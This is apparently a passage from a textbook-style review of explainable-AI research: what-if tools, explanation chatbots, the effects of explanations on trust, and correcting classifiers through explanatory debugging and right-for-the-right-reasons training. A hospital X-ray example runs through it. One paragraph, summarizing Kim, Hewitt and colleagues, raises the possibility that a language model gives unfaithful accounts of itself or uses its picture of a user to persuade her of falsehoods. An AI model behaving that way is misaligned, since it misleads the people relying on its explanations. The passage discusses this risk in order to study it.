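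Editing did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and it did not help people reject wrong predictions. But in the two tasks about defendants, people who could edit were more likely to say the AI's help was useful. Participants with interactive versions spent longer on the experiment, about 12 minutes compared with 7 for the others.

The experiment also suggests that editing can draw attention to the wrong features. In the two tasks about defendants, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own predictions. For pretrial release, people who had used the interactive version named age and type of offence more often and previous convictions less often, although convictions were among the best predictors of the outcome. For reoffending, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may reinforce people's existing biases. Some participants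 may instead have learned which features the model used, since race was one of the features most closely correlated with reoffending in that dataset. A what-if tool can show readers that a model relies on race, but not whether that reliance is justified.

Many people also don't know what to ask. In a pilot study with 15 students, some ignored the editing tool and others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." To fix this, the researchers added a video of the tool in use and a reminder to try it. The disappointing results came after these changes.

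The tool had another gap, similar to the problem with the covered mark. The researchers had trained the models for defendants only on people aged 25 or 26 and over, but half of the test cases involved younger people. A participant could move the age slider from 21 to 40 and compare the predictions, but the slider did not indicate that the training data included no 21-year-olds.

Editing doesn't always make people feel better informed either. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. About half could edit a mushroom's features and see the predicted probability and the SHAP scores change, while the rest saw a fixed chart. After five training mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations or their trust in the model. Five mushrooms may have been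 too few for the editing to matter.

### Choosing where the model looks

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to the X-ray query in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. They used a bird classifier that divides a photograph into 49 squares, compares these with squares in similar training photographs, and chooses a species from the matches. In the static version, participants saw the prediction and five training photographs of the predicted species, with the best-matching squares marked. In the interactive version, they could also choose which squares the classifier used and see its new prediction. Participants then accepted or rejected the original prediction, which was wrong half the time.

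The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They rejected 60.1% of wrong predictions and 14.8% of correct ones in the static version, and 59.4% and 13.2% in the interactive version. Their sensitivity (d'), a measure of how well they told wrong predictions from correct ones, was therefore between 1.3 and 1.4 in both versions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that participants had little to correct because most of the birds were clearly visible in the middle of the photo. Steering might help more when a model relies on the wrong part of an image, as the X-ray classifier does.

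People were more likely to accept a prediction that stayed the same after they moved the classifier's attention, whether the prediction was right or wrong. They rejected 53% of wrong predictions that stayed the same, 62% of those that changed to another wrong species, and 65% of those that changed to the right one. They accepted 91% of correct predictions that stayed the same and 75% of those that changed.

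So people trusted a prediction more if their query didn't change it, whether or not it was right. The photographs on which predictions changed may also have differed in other ways, such as how clearly they showed the bird, so the query's result may not explain the whole difference. Still, if the radiologist covers the wrong part of the X-ray and the score stays at 0.91, she may trust it more than she did before.

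### Dashboards and chatbots

He and colleagues tested the next step up in complexity. They recruited 306 people to judge ten loan applications, each described by 11 features such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of a model with 70% accuracy, and then decided again. The researchers assigned them to five conditions:

- the prediction with no explanation interface
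- the dashboard
- a rule-based chatbot, with buttons and menus for the questions
- an evaluative version of this chatbot, which steered people towards the three features behind their own first decision
- a chatbot run by a language-model agent, to which people could type any question

People with a chatbot had to look at at least two kinds of explanation for each loan. The table gives the averages. Relative self-reliance again measures how often people kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong, and relative AI reliance measures how often they switched from a wrong first answer when the advice was correct. The two rejection rates are approximate. They can be calculated from the reported accuracy and agreement because each loan had only two possible answers.

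| | No interface | Dashboard | Rule-based chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 30% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
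| Correct predictions rejected | 24% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| Minutes for the whole study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, and every group did worse than the model alone. But all four interfaces significantly lowered relative self-reliance, and the language-model agent lowered it significantly more than the dashboard did.

Accuracy stayed about level because people with an interface missed more of the model's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct predictions. Their sensitivity was close to zero with or without an interface, so the explanations mainly made them less willing to disagree with the model. With the language-model agent, they seem to have rejected correct predictions slightly more often than wrong ones.

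A company that looked only at accuracy could miss this. If the same rates held for a model that was wrong 10% of the time, accuracy would rise from about 71% with no interface to about 82% with the rule-based chatbot, even though the chatbot's users would catch fewer than half as many errors.

The exact figures call for some caution. With ten loans and a model that is right 70% of the time, everyone's ability to catch errors was measured on the same three wrong predictions. Unusually convincing explanations for one of them could have changed the results substantially. The researchers also added the language-model agent as a follow-up, so it was not in the plan they registered before collecting data. The fall in self-reliance across all four interfaces is more certain than the ranking among them.

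The evaluative chatbot did no better than the ordinary one, but it still showed a recommendation, so this was not a full test of Miller's evaluative AI. Benk and Miller's results suggest that showing a recommendation may by itself lower people's standard of evidence.

### Whether people understood the model better

In the loan study, people's ratings of their own understanding of the AI system did not differ significantly between the conversational interface and the dashboard. He and colleagues claim in their abstract that the conversational interface gave people a better understanding, but they write in their results that they found no support for this hypothesis. Their claim of higher trust is also weak. People with the dashboard or either rule-based chatbot found the system more understandable and predictable than people with no interface did, but these ratings did not differ significantly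 between the chatbots and the dashboard.

The researchers also tried to measure understanding objectively by comparing the three features people named as most important for their own decision with the SHAP ranking of what mattered to the model. People who used the language-model agent matched the ranking significantly less well than people with the other interfaces.

This measures something narrower than understanding. A loan officer who saw that the model relied on a bad feature, and so ignored it herself, would score lower even though she understood the model. But the agent's users also agreed with 89% of the model's predictions, so they seem to have accepted its conclusions without adopting its reasons.

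### Chat compared with a page of answers

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from a more favourable test. Forty-two people used the weather, the time and the season to predict how many bikes customers would rent in an hour. They also saw a model's prediction and charts showing how much each feature added to it or subtracted from it. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds.

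Participants knew that the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each one. During practice, one group could question a chatbot built on a language model, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups then made predictions on new cases without the chatbot or the page.

Both groups made more accurate predictions than the model. The model's average error was about 121 rentals, compared with 101 for the chatbot group and 98 for the other group. The chatbot group correctly answered 50% of questions about how the model worked, and the other group 47%. When asked to identify where the model went badly wrong, the chatbot group scored 34% and the other group 31%. Guessing would have given 20% and 17%. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

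Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this result substantially, but 42 people are too few to be confident of that. The 95% interval for the difference in error runs from roughly 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to 15 against it. Participants made only modest use of the help, and every group had some, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of help helped participants beat the model or whether practice with the true answers was enough.

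These participants may have done better than the loan participants because they had practice with feedback and a warning about the model. It may also have helped that they could adjust a number slightly instead of having to accept or reject a verdict. Before building a chatbot, a hospital could give radiologists similar practice by showing them past errors with confirmed diagnoses.

### Why answers can reduce scrutiny

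He and colleagues think their participants suffered from the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Someone may feel sure she knows how a zip works until she has to explain it. A reader who has opened four charts about a loan may likewise feel sure she knows how the model works and stop looking for mistakes.

The evidence for this in the loan experiment is indirect. People who thought they understood the system better, found the explanations more useful or trusted the system more also tended to overrely on it. But a general willingness to trust machines could produce all of these. A more direct test would be to have people rate their understanding, predict the model's output for several edited applications, and then rate their understanding again. Poor predictions followed by lower ratings would show that they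 had overestimated their understanding.

Fluent text may make the problem worse. The language-model agent could turn a chart into a smooth paragraph that addressed the person's own question, and its users kept the fewest right answers when given wrong advice. This fits earlier findings that confident wording made people less likely to flag errors and that chatbot explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. However, the agent's users also differed from the rule-based chatbot's users in how they asked questions and how long they spent. To isolate the effect of fluent text, researchers would need to compare plain and polished wordings of the same explainer results.

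People may also ask only questions that confirm what they already think. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia might ask which parts of the lung support that diagnosis, and a feature attribution will always find some that contributed to the score. She could get accurate answers to five such questions without learning that the score depends on the mark. Kruschel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that misconceptions can survive explanations because of confirmation bias. None of these experiments has measured how often readers ask confirming questions or compared the results with those of more critical questions, though a designer could do so from a log of the conversations.

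### When a language model explains itself

In the loan chatbots, the language model described the results of explainers applied to a separate model. A person can also ask a language model about its own behaviour. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that researchers should develop such conversations into a method.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues define agentic interpretability as a multi-turn conversation in which a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. The model infers what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to choose what to explain next. The person, in turn, learns to predict the model better. They contrast this with inspective methods, which examine a model's inner workings directly.

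One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a chess tutor built on a program that plays better than any human. The tutor could infer from a player's answers that she understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It could then set puzzles just beyond her ability to teach her an idea that no human player has used. A similar system in a hospital might discuss a diagnosis with the radiologist in terms of the lungs and with the developer in terms of the training data. The paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it in an experiment.

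One objection is that two radiologists who ask about the same output in a different order may come away with different beliefs about the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on the conversation makes the method hard to reproduce or compare with others. They suggest having the model write a summary at the end, which people could check and share. But a summary of one conversation doesn't show what another would have brought up. Their proposed test of understanding is more helpful, because both radiologists could finish by predicting the model's output for the same new cases.

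Another objection is that a model's account of itself may be unfaithful. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues compare language models to native speakers, who can speak fluently without being able to state the rules of their grammar. For example, a model that handles long documents badly may give no sign of this when someone asks how to improve its answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that the person and the model investigate together, with the person posing hypothetical inputs and both examining the outputs. The model's explanation is then a hypothesis to test against those outputs.

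A picture of the reader could also help a model persuade her of something false. In the loan experiment, overreliance was already higher with the agent, though its designers had not asked it to model what each person understood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues note that a language model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. They accept that the approach may not suit models that deceive people, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. A possible exception is questioning a model while changing its internal workings, which lets researchers check whether its explanations match the changes.

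### Questions about a reasoning trace

A reader can also question a reasoning trace without relying on the model that wrote it. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify the earlier sentences each one depends on. ReasonDiag looks up factual claims on the web and checks logical steps with a solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The reader can pick a suspicious step and trace it back to its premises or forward to the conclusions that depend on it.

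In one example, a model works out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. Its trace gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts correctly. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error. By following the subtraction back to its premise, she can find the wrong year and see that the final answer depends on it.

ReasonDiag might therefore help with flaws that are hard to notice in a long text. The user evidence comes from interviews with 16 people, who found that it helped them understand traces and locate errors. Interviews can't establish how many wrong answers people would reject, or how many correct ones. The tool flags a factual claim whenever it finds conflicting sources or none, and leaves the reader to check, so false alarms are likely. It tests whether the written reasoning is sound, not whether the model used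 that reasoning to reach its answer.

### Making queries diagnostic

A query is diagnostic if its result is much more likely when the model is wrong than when it is right, or the other way round. The hospital can measure this on past X-rays. Suppose it covers the corner of each image in the earlier set of 1,000, where the classifier was wrong on 100. The prediction changes for 20 of the wrong outputs and 45 of the correct ones:

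| After covering the corner | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Prediction stays the same | 80 | 855 | 9% |

Before the query, 10% of outputs were wrong. A changed prediction is therefore a good reason to read the lungs again, but an unchanged one provides almost no reassurance. If the screen showed these percentages beside the result, the radiologist would be less likely to take an unchanged prediction as proof that it is correct, as the bird experts seem to have done.

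Once the hospital knows about a confounder, the software should run the query automatically. It could cover the corner of every image and alert the radiologist only when the prediction changes. She would get 65 alerts in 1,000 images and would not have to suspect the mark or think of the right question. The hospital would still need to check whether she starts to dismiss the alerts, since more than two-thirds of them would be about correct predictions.

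Some reasonable-sounding queries don't work. For example, the software could add a mark to unmarked images to look for pneumonias that the classifier missed. The mark would probably raise the scores of healthy patients too, so a higher score would be weak evidence of illness. Finding those pneumonias requires an independent reading of the lungs.

For questions that the reader chooses herself, several features could reduce the risk of false confidence:

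- The software asks her to guess the new score before it shows the result. If she expects 0.85 and sees 0.40, she learns that she had misunderstood the classifier.
- It answers a confirming question together with its opposite. When she asks what supports pneumonia, she also sees what counts against it and the smallest change that would switch the prediction.
- It displays the query it ran and the number that came back, above any text from a language model. She can then notice if the software misread her question or added a reason of its own.
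- It warns her when an edited image is unlike anything in the training data.

These suggestions follow from the failures in the experiments, but no experiment tested them together. A hospital should compare its query interface with a fixed page of answers as well as with the bare score, because the page is cheaper and may work equally well. It should also measure how much time the interface adds. In the loan experiment, people with the language-model agent took 40 minutes longer than people with no interface, or about four minutes per loan. At that rate, a radiologist with forty images would need more than two and a half extra hours.

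The software should record every query and its result. One radiologist's query concerns one patient, but if the score drops sharply whenever anyone covers the same corner of the image, the developer has evidence of a fault in the classifier.

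## Letting readers correct the model

A developer can learn from a log of queries that the classifier relies on the scanner mark, but it will keep doing so until someone changes the model. A correction from the radiologist can lead to that change.

### Labels, features and reasons

The radiologist can correct the classifier's answer, the features it uses in general, or its reason for one answer.

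| Correction | What the radiologist enters | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "This patient does not have pneumonia" | Adds the image to the training data with the right diagnosis |
| Feature | "Never use this corner of the image" | Removes the corner from every image, or lowers its weight in the model |
| Reason | "This patient has pneumonia, but the mark is not evidence of it" | Retrains the model to give the same answer for this image without using the mark |

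Suppose the patient with a score of 0.91 does have pneumonia. Then the label is already right, so correcting labels can't fix the problem.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built a small example of this problem from images of 25 coloured squares. Two rules fitted the data equally well: an image was positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if the three middle squares of its top row all had different colours. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so correct labels alone could not show which rule the researchers wanted the model to learn. Correcting the model's reasons steered one type of model towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another type that was poorly suited to rules about so few squares.

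The difference also matters in everyday software. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's emails about hockey to go into her sports folder. If she moves one of these emails to the folder, she corrects a label, and the program may classify everything from Bob as sport. If she adds "hockey" to the words for that folder, she corrects a feature, and the program is less likely to misinterpret the correction.

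### Explanatory debugging

In what Kulesza and colleagues call explanatory debugging, the system explains a prediction and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages by topic. For each folder, it multiplies the share of training messages in that folder by the probability of each word in the new message appearing there. It then picks the folder with the highest result.

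The screen shows both parts of this calculation. A bar chart gives the folder sizes, and a word cloud shows which words mattered. A word appears larger the more its probability differs between the two folders. The user can add a word, remove one or change its importance.

Kulesza and colleagues report that this approach increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional system. But these participants had both better explanations and more ways to make corrections, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

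A later experiment suggests that the kind of correction people make may affect a model's accuracy more than whether they see an explanation. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to review 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some corrected the labels, and others named three useful words for each email. When the researchers applied the corrections afterwards, the classifier's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with labels and 86.2% with words. Seeing an explanation changed these figures by less than 0.2 percentage points. The classifier had learned from only 16 emails, so 20 corrections could improve it much more than they would improve a model trained on 100,000 X-rays.

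EluciDebug can apply a correction immediately because every word has its own adjustable number. The X-ray classifier is a neural network in which no number represents the scanner mark alone, so the developer has to retrain it.

### Turning a correction into new examples

Teso and Kersting proposed a general procedure for this, called explanatory interactive learning:

1. The algorithm selects a case, often one where the model is unsure.
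2. The model predicts a label.
3. An explainer scores how much each part of the input contributed.
4. The reader checks the prediction and the explanation, and corrects them if necessary.
5. The algorithm adds the correction to the training data and retrains the model.
6. The cycle repeats until the reader's time runs out or the model is good enough.

At step 4, if the prediction and the explanation are both right, the reader does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label and can ignore the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she selects the parts that the model should not have used.

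Their algorithm, CAIPI, turns that selection into counterexamples, which are altered copies of the input with the same label. (The name comes from the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the researchers used LIME as the explainer.) The reader's correction is the set

C = {j : |wⱼ| > 0 and the reader believes part j is irrelevant}

where wⱼ is the weight that the explainer gave to part j. For each part in C, the algorithm makes c copies of the input and changes only that part. It therefore adds c × |C| examples, where |C| is the number of parts the reader selected.

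Suppose LIME gives a weight of 0.45 to the corner with the scanner mark, 0.20 to a cloudy area in the lung and 0.05 to a patch near the shoulder. The radiologist confirms the pneumonia and marks the corner and the shoulder patch as irrelevant. With c = 3, CAIPI adds three copies with the corner altered and three with the shoulder patch altered, all labelled "pneumonia". After retraining, the classifier should depend more on the lung, because the cloudy area is in all the copies and the scanner mark is missing from some.

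The developer has to choose what goes in the corner. CAIPI allows random values, some other fixed value, or the same part of another training image with the same label. The last option would work badly here, because many other pneumonia images also have the mark. A blank corner from a fixed-scanner image would be better.

As when readers answer first, the hospital should include some randomly chosen results that the model is confident about, because an algorithm that picks only uncertain cases would miss marked images with high scores.

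### How many corrections it takes

The mark may still be useful to the classifier after many corrections. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pneumonia images, of which 600 are marked, and 1,000 healthy images, of which 100 are marked. The mark is then six times as common among the pneumonia images. If radiologists correct all 600 and CAIPI adds one unmarked copy of each, 600 of 1,600 pneumonia images (37.5%) have the mark, which is still 3.75 times the rate among healthy images. The copies also increase the share of pneumonia images in the training data from 50% to 62%, which could raise the pneumonia scores of all patients.

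It would be better to copy every image, including those of healthy patients, and remove the mark from copies of marked images and add it to copies of unmarked ones. Each copy would keep the original's diagnosis. Half the images in each diagnostic group would then have the mark, so the mark would no longer help to predict pneumonia. But this is a feature correction, because it treats the mark as irrelevant everywhere. The radiologist's corrections of individual reasons can help the developer decide whether treating it that way is justified.

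Teso and Kersting's test also depended on correcting every image. They used pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 48% of the test images right without corrections, 82% with one counterexample for every training image, and 85% with three. A program made the corrections in place of a reader, without any errors. Complete, accurate corrections can therefore work, but the test didn't measure how many a busy radiologist would need to make.

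### Penalising the wrong region

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, also used a method that needs no extra images. It changes the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. They adapted the "right for the right reasons" loss, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had published in 2017:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ cₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂hₙⱼ (Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

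The first term, for right answers, grows when the model gives a low probability to the correct class. For image n and class k, yₙₖ is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 if it does not, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The weight cₖ compensates for some classes being rarer than others.

The second term is for right reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the reader has marked place j in image n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if the value at that place, hₙⱼ, changed slightly. The loss is therefore higher if the model is sensitive to a place marked as irrelevant. The third term is a standard penalty on large values of the model's parameters, θᵢ.

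Ross and colleagues measured sensitivity to the input. Schramowski and colleagues measured it at the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid that summarises the features detected in each part of the image, and took their heat maps from the same layer.

Suppose the radiologist marks one place on the X-ray, the corner. With two equally weighted classes, the expression in square brackets equals (1 − 2p) × s, where p is the pneumonia score and s is how much the log-odds of pneumonia rise when the value at the corner rises by one unit. The table compares two versions of the classifier on one image of a patient with pneumonia and leaves out the third term.

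| | Relies heavily on the mark | Relies on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia score, p | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity to the corner, s | 2 | 0.2 |
| Right-answer term, −log p | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Squared bracket | 2.69 | 0.01 |
| Loss if λ₁ = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Loss if λ₁ = 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

With λ₁ = 0.1, the version that relies less on the mark has the lower loss, so training moves towards it. With λ₁ = 0.01, the penalty is too small to outweigh the higher score, so the classifier keeps using the mark. Ross and colleagues advise setting λ₁ so that the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. The developer should try several values and test each model.

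### Sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues tried the method on a real scientific problem. They photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf on a nutrient jelly called agar. Some discs were healthy and others were infected with a fungus. One network was trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. It reached 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Heat maps showed that it identified infected leaves largely from the agar, which reflected light differently under infected and healthy leaves.

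A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason. The researchers marked it as irrelevant in every image and retrained the network. They had no test images without the confounder, so they replaced the background of the existing ones in two ways:

| Background of the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the background areas | 81% | 87% |
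| Average colour of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing. The correction made the network much more accurate when it could not rely on the agar, although it scored slightly lower on the original images. A hospital could see the same pattern if its test X-rays come from the same scanners as its training data. A classifier that has stopped using the mark may score lower on those X-rays, and a manager who looked only at that score would reject a good correction.

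The correction also seems to have been incomplete. If the corrected network had ignored the background, replacing the background should have made no difference, but accuracy fell from 95% to 87% or 82%. Part of the fall may have come from unnatural edges where the new background met the leaf. A second network, trained on ordinary colour images, visibly kept using the background whatever settings the researchers tried. They think colour images contain less information about the disease in the leaf itself, which left that network with less to use instead.

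### Watching a model learn

Corrections, and the explanations people see while making them, may also affect whether people trust the model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated AI learning to recognise images whose top two corners were white. In each of three sessions, the students watched five rounds of predictions and feedback. The AI was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The sessions differed only in the explanations, which highlighted the two squares that had mattered most.

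| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations reached the right rule | Explanations did not reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Explanations therefore changed what students believed even though the predictions were the same. With 17 students, 12% is two people. Each student also saw all three sessions, so comparing the sessions may have influenced their answers. Schramowski and colleagues later gave 106 people one version each, with 30 images, and again found that wrong explanations lowered trust when the predictions were correct.

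In both studies, someone else supplied the labels, and the participants did not correct anything. They also knew the correct rule in advance, and each image had only nine squares, so flaws were much easier to spot than in the longer explanations where Park and colleagues found that people often missed them.

### Trust after giving corrections

The evidence on how giving feedback affects trust is mixed. Smith-Renner and colleagues ran their email experiment twice, with 180 people each time. In the first version, where the classifier was wrong on five of the 20 emails, they asked participants whether they would feel frustrated using it to sort their boss's email. The table shows the share who agreed.

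| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

People who saw an explanation but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. Explanations raised frustration and feedback lowered it, but the researchers found no significant interaction between the two. The experiment therefore does not establish that explanations annoy people because they reveal faults that people cannot fix. Participants' comments suggest that they mainly disliked the poor classifier, whose faults the explanations made obvious. Feedback also raised trust, while explanations lowered it.

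In the second version, the classifier misclassified only two emails, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But people who had to name useful words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that giving feedback lowered trust. In the experiment, 153 people saw 90 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. In half the conditions, people could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. In the others, they only said whether the system had got each image right. The system made 18 errors in every condition, but depending on the condition, its accuracy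 over three rounds rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

People who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable. Smith-Renner and colleagues' results were partly similar. With the poor classifier, people who named useful words thought it less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, but they trusted it more. A hospital should therefore ask about trust and perceived accuracy separately.

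Lower trust could be an improvement if people had trusted the system too much. The system was right 80% of the time overall. If people without feedback guessed 90% and people with feedback guessed 82%, feedback would have made their estimates more accurate, but if the guesses were 80% and 72%, it would have made them less accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues' tests show that estimates were lower with feedback, which fits either case. Feedback did not significantly affect how people judged the change in accuracy between rounds, and the experiment didn't measure whether people would rely on the system appropriately.

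People who give corrections may also expect too much of the next version. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, 82% of those who gave feedback thought the classifier would now correctly classify a particular email it had got wrong before, compared with 53% of those who gave none. A radiologist who has flagged the corner might assume the problem is gone and stop looking for it.

### Whether the order of errors matters

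The order in which readers see errors might also affect their corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where the AI had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In the first experiment, all participants saw the same 40 images, but the AI's errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the group. People who saw most of the errors early accepted wrong boxes slightly less on difficult images. Their boxes overlapped the AI's wrong ones by 19% on average, compared with 24% for the other groups. In the second experiment, the AI's accuracy in the first session differed between participants, and the researchers then told them the AI had been updated. Its accuracy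 in the first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with it in the second.

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order is not a serious problem for this kind of learning, and suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. Because every participant could make corrections, the experiments do not test whether giving feedback lowers trust, but they do support telling readers clearly when a new version arrives.

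### Mistaken and biased corrections

The same data show that readers can damage explanations that were already right. When the AI's box in the first experiment was correct, people's final boxes overlapped it by 92% on easy images but only 67% on difficult ones. When the AI's box was wrong, people raised the average overlap with the face from about 12.5% to 69%.

Whether corrections help overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Across easy and difficult images, people's corrections reduced overlap by 20 percentage points when the AI's box was correct and increased it by about 56 when the box was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, accepting every correction would make the boxes worse on average once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The blur and the time limit made this task unusually hard, so the figure does not apply to radiologists. But any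 hospital that accepts all corrections faces the same trade-off, and the net effect of those corrections gets worse as the model improves.

In their survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) warn that mistakes in corrected explanations may do more damage than mistakes in labels, because an explanation conveys more information. Corrections from different people can also conflict. One radiologist may tell the classifier to ignore the edge of the lung because it often misreads that area, while another wants it to look there for fluid. If the software simply applies the latest correction, the classifier's behaviour will depend on which radiologist corrected it last.

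A consistent bias is harder to detect than a conflict. Suppose a radiologist tends to overlook infections behind the heart and marks that area as irrelevant whenever the heat map highlights it. After retraining, the classifier may miss the same infections. It might agree with her more often, which would look like progress, but it would no longer catch her mistakes.

A reader can also try to correct a fault that the model doesn't have. If an unfaithful heat map highlights a rib that had no effect on the score, marking the rib as irrelevant wastes the reader's time and may teach the classifier to ignore useful parts of the image. Before using such a correction, the developer can cover the rib in the image and see whether the score changes.

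### Corrections that change nothing

Kulesza and colleagues recommend that a system always honour user feedback, citing research on learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the device seemed to disregard it. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study had similar doubts about whether their feedback mattered. Kulesza and colleagues also say that users should be able to undo a correction and see its effects, even small ones.

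A hospital should not put every correction into a classifier that many people use. It can still respect a radiologist's feedback by telling her what happened to it. The screen could show that her correction is waiting for review, that the new version uses it, or that the developer rejected it because the mark had no effect on the score. She could still change the report on her own patient immediately.

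People who tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong can easily think they have corrected the language model. The rest of the conversation may improve, but the model itself usually stays the same. Other users will get the same wrong answer unless the developer collects the feedback and uses it in training, or changes the instructions that every conversation starts with. Software that saves a note about one user's preferences changes only that user's later conversations. The interface should make clear which of these effects a correction will have.

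### A clean heat map and the same fault

Retraining can also correct the explanation without removing the confounder's influence. The "right for the right reasons" loss penalises sensitivity to small changes. If the classifier reacts to the presence of the mark but not to its exact brightness, making the mark slightly darker would not change the score, so the penalty would be close to zero. Removing the mark completely could still change the score a lot. In the two-class example, the penalty is also zero at a score of 0.5, because 1 − 2p is then zero.

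The classifier could also switch to the patient's posture, as it might after the developer cropped the corners. Teso and colleagues describe a related problem in which a heat map highlights a red sports car but does not show whether the model used its colour, its type or the fact that it was a car. They cite work in which correcting highlighted regions did not stop a model from relying on a confounder, but corrections expressed as concepts and logical rules did.

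The same concern applies to language models when developers train them on corrected reasoning traces. In the earlier loan example, the postcode could still decide the outcome after the model is trained to write a better paragraph about income. To test for this, the developer should change only the postcode and compare the decisions.

### Repairs that harm other patients

Suppose radiologists have corrected many marked images and CAIPI has added unmarked copies, all labelled "pneumonia". The hospital tests the old and new classifiers on the same 1,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The old version misclassifies 100 and the new one 85.

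| | Old errors fixed | New errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner, 300 images | 34 | 5 | 29 more right |
| Fixed scanners, 700 images | 6 | 20 | 14 fewer right |
| All images | 40 | 25 | 15 more right |

Overall accuracy has risen from 90% to 91.5%, but patients on the fixed scanners are worse off. If the update made no difference to them, a split as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur by chance only about 1 time in 100. A likely cause is that the added copies made the classifier predict pneumonia more often in unmarked images, which increased false alarms. The radiologists who made the corrections might not notice if they mostly read portable images.

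One alternative is to leave the model unchanged and add a rule that changes its output in certain cases. Teso and colleagues describe such a method as a "band-aid" that needs no retraining but works less well the further the desired behaviour is from the model's own. Limiting the rule to one hospital or scanner at least keeps its flaws from affecting everyone else while the developer prepares a proper repair.

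### Checks before accepting an update

The following checks cover these failures. The hospital should set the pass marks before seeing the results, so that nobody adjusts them to suit the new version.

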